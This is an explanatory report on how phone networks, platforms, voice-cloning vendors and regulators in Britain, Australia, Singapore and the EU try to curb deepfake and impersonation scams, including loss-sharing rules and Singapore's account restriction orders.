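Phone networks can sometimes stop scammers from faking a relative's number. If a call arrives from abroad but shows a domestic landline number, the network can usually block it, because a landline stays in one place. Calls showing a mobile number are harder to screen because the real owner may be on holiday, so the network first has to check whether that phone is abroad.

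Large American phone companies have had to use another method, called STIR/SHAKEN, since 2021. The caller's company attaches a digital signature to the number, and the receiving company checks it. A valid signature is evidence that the caller is entitled to use the number, but it doesn't show whose voice is on the line.

These measures make it harder to pair a cloned voice with a trusted number, a combination that the small *You Creep!* study found highly persuasive. They would not have helped Del Mastro, who answered a call from an unknown number. They also don't apply to WhatsApp calls, which travel over the internet, and both of Singapore's fake video conferences began with WhatsApp messages.

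Even a large number of blocked calls would be weak evidence that these measures prevent losses, because most people ignore most scam calls and an autodialer can call again.

British data suggest that calls deserve attention even though most scams start online. Frontier Economics cites figures in which calls and texts account for 12 per cent of cases and 31 per cent of losses, while online platforms account for 69 per cent of cases and 30 per cent of losses. The average loss from a scam that began with a call or text was therefore about six times as large as the loss from one that began on an online platform.

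### Duties for platforms

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework will require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Under the draft codes, they must also quickly undo any action they take against something that turns out not to be a scam, according to the law firm Mallesons. Another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, says the maximum penalty is A$50 million per contravention and that victims will be able to sue for damages.

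Most of Australia's framework wasn't yet in force when INTERPOL launched its campaign. Firms had to join a free complaints service by 1 September 2026, but most duties start on 31 March 2027, according to the *Scams Prevention Framework* page of ASIC, the country's financial regulator. The government registered the general rules on 31 August, but the detailed codes for each sector were still in preparation that month. By March 2026, the Treasury had identified 15 major delays in its preparations, according to the Australian National Audit Office.

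The government has also proposed how to divide victims' losses. According to HWL Ebsworth, a law firm, companies that had breached their duties would share the loss equally, and victims would get losses under A$3,000 back without having to show a breach. For larger losses, a bank that had met its duties might therefore pay nothing, while a platform that had ignored reports about a scammer's account would pay. This addresses a complaint Frontier Economics heard from many people in Britain, that banks pay for scams that start on other companies' services. But victims may find it hard to prove what a platform failed to do.

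Singapore has more specific rules for the services that scammers use to make contact. The Singapore Police Force's *Code of Practice for Online Messaging and Conferencing Services* (2026) took effect on 17 August for services that the authorities designate. Designated services must find and remove content that impersonates public figures, brands or businesses with verified accounts. This duty doesn't cover imitations of private individuals, such as a user's brother, probably because a platform has no way to know what they look or sound like.

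For private citizens, the more useful duties concern unknown accounts. Services must warn users about them and give details such as the account's age and country of registration. A finance director might hesitate if a message from his "boss" came from an account created abroad last week. The authorities can also tell services to hide an unknown account's name and picture until the user saves it as a contact. In the false prime minister case, the scammers' first message came from an account with a stolen photograph.

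Warnings about unknown accounts don't help if a scammer has hijacked a friend's real one. The code requires services to look for hijacked accounts and to act on users' reports within 24 hours. That may protect the next victim but is too slow for someone already on a call. Services have until 31 January 2027 to comply (Abu Hassan, 2026, *Singapore Enhances Safeguards Against Online Scams, Compliance By End-Jan 2027*), so it is too early to say whether the code works.

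### Consent checks and labels

Companies that sell voice cloning could ask for proof that the speaker has agreed. Only two of the six products in Consumer Reports' 2025 test, Descript and Resemble AI, asked users to do more than tick a box. Descript had the speaker read out a consent statement, which is a real obstacle for a scammer who has only a video of the person. Resemble AI asked for a live recording, which is a weaker check because a scammer can play an old clip into the microphone. The products may have changed since.

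Better checks would make cloning harder for unskilled criminals, the group that worries INTERPOL most. A company that knows its customers' identities can also help police trace a clone. But people can run freely available models such as Qwen3-TTS on their own computers, where nobody checks consent, and some vendors sell deepfake software specifically to criminals. No published study appears to show whether consent checks have reduced scams.

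Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI tools to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties from 2 August 2026. However, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to give tools already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks, so some tools may not add them yet.

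Scammers won't disclose that a voice is artificial. A hidden watermark could expose it, but only if the scammer's tool adds one, the watermark survives the phone network's compression and the victim's phone checks for it. Watermarks are more useful where a platform can scan a file before publishing it, as with a fake investment advertisement. They could also help police who obtain a recording afterwards. A missing watermark doesn't show that a recording or file is genuine, and people who get used to seeing labels may trust unlabelled fakes more.

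### What Singapore does for a deepfake victim

Singapore has rules for banks, phone companies and platforms, but its rule on sharing losses doesn't help most scam victims. The Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024, according to the law firm Allen & Gledhill (2024). It gives banks and mobile networks specific duties and expects them to compensate victims if they fail to meet them. But IMDA (2023), the country's telecoms and media regulator, describes its scope as "unauthorised transactions arising from phishing scams". The framework doesn't cover someone who personally sends money to a scammer posing as a relative or colleague, because they authorised the payment.

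The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8 per cent of scam cases in the first half of 2026. The table compares Singapore's rules with those in Britain and Australia.

| | Britain | Singapore | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers payments victims make themselves? | Yes, with exceptions | No | Yes |
| When do firms pay? | Whether or not they were at fault | If they failed in a duty | If they failed in a duty; automatically for small losses (proposed) |
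| Which firms can be liable? | Sending and receiving payment firms | Banks, payment firms and mobile networks | Banks, phone companies and platforms |
| State in late 2026 | In force since October 2024 | In force since December 2024 | Most duties start in March 2027 |

Singapore has reduced its scam losses without general refunds for victims. In the first half of 2026, scam cases fell by 14.4 per cent and losses by 17.9 per cent from a year earlier. The police say they and their partners prevented at least S$127 million in further losses by contacting people while they were being scammed.

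It is hard to tell which measures reduced the number of cases. The police cite a 14.1 per cent fall in cases on designated online services as a sign that platforms' safeguards matter, but cases overall fell by about the same proportion. "Fake friend" calls, the category closest to INTERPOL's family example, fell significantly, but impersonation scams on social media rose by 48 per cent to 587, so some scammers may have changed their methods. Most of these social media scams used hijacked WhatsApp accounts, and victims typically discovered the fraud after they had paid, by checking with the account's real owner.

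Companies did worse, with losses to business email compromise almost tripling to S$57.3 million. If the police included the US$36.3 million that one firm sent in April to someone impersonating a chairman, that case alone would account for more than the whole increase. The figures may therefore not reflect a general rise.

New technology helps people verify calls from institutions more than calls from relatives. Major banks' apps now notify customers when the bank is really calling, and the government plans to give its agencies a single recognisable number prefix. To verify calls from relatives in a similar way, a family would have to agree on its own check, such as a safe word.

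Singapore also has a law for victims who refuse to believe a warning. Since 1 July 2025, the Protection from Scams Act has allowed police to order banks to block a likely victim's transfers, cash withdrawals and use of credit. The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025) explains that officers consider whether the person has already sent money and is still in contact with the scammer. An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it up to five times. The person can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, but Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Framework for restriction orders under Protection from Scams Act 2025* notes that the order stays in force during the appeal.

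This power works much better against a long online romance scam than a fake kidnapping, which is usually over before the police hear about it. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* gives the example of a 64-year-old woman who lost S$400,000 to a supposed lover. The power also seriously restricts an adult's right to spend their own money, and the government calls it a last resort.

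Police had issued only 12 restriction orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Ten of the 12 people asked to withdraw money for daily expenses, and the police agreed each time. One order ended because police no longer thought the person was at risk. Two ended only because police had used all five extensions, and the ministry doesn't say whether those people then sent the money. The ministry has put off a gentler system of transaction limits because banks said it would require major changes to their software.
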